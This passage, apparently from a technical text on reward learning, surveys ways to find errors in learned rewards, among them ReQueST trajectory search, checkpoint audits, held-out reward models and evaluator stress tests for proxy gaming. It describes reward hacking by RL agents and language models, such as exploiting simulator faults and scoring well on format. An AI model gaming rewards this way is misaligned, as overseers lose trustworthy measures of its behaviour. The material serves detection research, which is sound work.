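When no true reward exists, one option is to search for the behaviour that the learned reward likes best and show it to a person before training a policy. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST around this idea. It first learns a model of how the environment behaves from recorded episodes. It then searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

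learned return of τ + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model trains on the labels, and the search starts again. ReQueST also searches for trajectories with low predicted reward, trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and trajectories unlike any already labelled.

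Reddy and colleagues tested this in a square area with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. Training episodes began in the lower left, so the policy rarely came near the trap. Reward models trained on these episodes wrongly rewarded moving up and to the right, past the goal. Agents using these models failed 75% of the time when they later started in the upper right. ReQueST generated hypothetical positions all over the map. Its reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agents never entered the trap.

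The weight λ controls how realistic the trajectories have to be. Setting λ to 0 lets the search propose impossible movements. This worked best in the navigation task because the agent had to learn about places it couldn't easily reach. In a car-racing game with image observations, where unrealistic images can be hard for a person to judge, the best results came from allowing only trajectories that were possible under the environment model.

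These experiments used programs with access to the true reward in place of people, and each result comes from three seeds. They show that the search can find errors in the reward, but they don't show that a person would recognise those errors in a video.

### Auditing a few checkpoints

People can also judge real episodes from a few checkpoints instead of the whole run. A small audit can miss rare exploits. If an exploit occurs in 10% of episodes, a random sample of 20 will miss it 12% of the time, and a sample of 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time. The episodes with the highest learned return are a better place to look for exploits, but estimating the success rate requires a random sample.

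Audits also need to be fairly large to detect a decline. Suppose the true success rate falls from 70% to 50% between two checkpoints. With 30 episodes from each, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so the drop could easily be mistaken for noise. With 100 from each, it is about 7 points. Shuffling the episodes and hiding which checkpoint they came from prevents raters from expecting later behaviour to be better.

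### Training a second reward model

A researcher can also set aside some of the preference data, train a second reward model on it, and use that model only for evaluation. This resembles the use of gold reward models with language models, but a gold model's scores are treated as the truth in its experiment. The second model has errors. Setting data aside also leaves less for training the reward model used to train the policy.

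Gleave and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for benchmarks, using a reward fitted to a large human dataset in place of the true reward. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if this substitute is within 0.10 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.20 from the substitute, the learned reward is between 0.10 and 0.30 from the true reward. The 0.10 bound has to come from an independent measurement on the same transitions.

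They also suggest grouping reward models trained with different methods or data by their distance from one another, since a large group is more likely to be correct. That is reasonable if the models tend to make different mistakes. In the tomato gridworld, though, five networks trained on the same comparisons probably all learned to reward repeat visits, so they would have formed a close group around the wrong reward.

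If the held-out model's return falls while the training reward rises during policy training, that is a good reason to look at videos. A widening gap between the two is weaker evidence on its own, since noise in the training reward can cause one.

### Evaluator stress tests

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, check whether a high score survives changes that shouldn't matter. In a simulated task, the tester might slightly alter the physics. If the reward disappears, the agent may have been exploiting a fault in the simulator. For a language model's answer, the tester might turn bullet points into paragraphs without changing the meaning. The test compares the resulting loss of score, Δ_format, with the loss from changing the content, Δ_content:

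G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

A high G means the score depended mostly on format. The score of one good summary in the paper fell by 0.08 from format changes and by 0.15 from content changes, which gives a G of 0.35.

The paper gives the formula's range as 0 to 1, but in its example of a gamed answer, the losses are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives 1.6. The content changes also include paraphrases that must preserve the meaning. A perfect evaluator would score these the same as the original, so a small Δ_content does not necessarily indicate gaming.

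Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from 15 reinforcement-learning environments. About 78% of the episodes that the method flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and it found about 82% of all such cases. For language models, these figures were 74% and 79%, and about 17% of the labelled answers were gamed. In a run where gaming was rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false. If only 2% of answers were gamed and the method still flagged 6.2% of honest answers, about four in five alarms would be false.

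Akter and colleagues report that their detector gave warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline, in language-model runs with ten checkpoints each. The detector tracked the correlation between the evaluator's scores and human scores. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, this correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the run, and the detector raised the alarm at the fourth checkpoint. Because the detector needed regular human ratings, the result is better evidence for auditing checkpoints than for using stress tests alone. The study counted a decline as noticeable only once people preferred the model's answers less than half the time, and quality could have fallen considerably by then.

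In control tasks, failing a stress test can also reflect fragility rather than reward exploitation. A walking policy that doesn't exploit its reward may fall when friction changes, while a robot that opens the wrong drawer would probably keep opening it.

### Errors that a substitute may share with the reward

Agreement between a substitute and the learned reward is reassuring only if they would be likely to make different mistakes.

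| Substitute | Errors it may share with the learned reward | How to make it more independent |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined trajectories | The environment model and the reward model may lack data on the same behaviour, and the person may misjudge it again | Replay the trajectories in the real simulator and show a second view |
| Audit of checkpoints | The raters may have the same blind spots or misunderstanding of the task as the original labellers | Use new raters, another camera and recorded object positions |
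| Held-out reward model | Both models may have learned from similar clips, the same labellers or the same pretrained network | Label new clips of the current policy and use a different network |
| Stress test | The evaluator may misjudge the original and altered versions in the same way, especially if nobody thought to alter the exploited feature | Choose the changes after watching the highest-scoring episodes |
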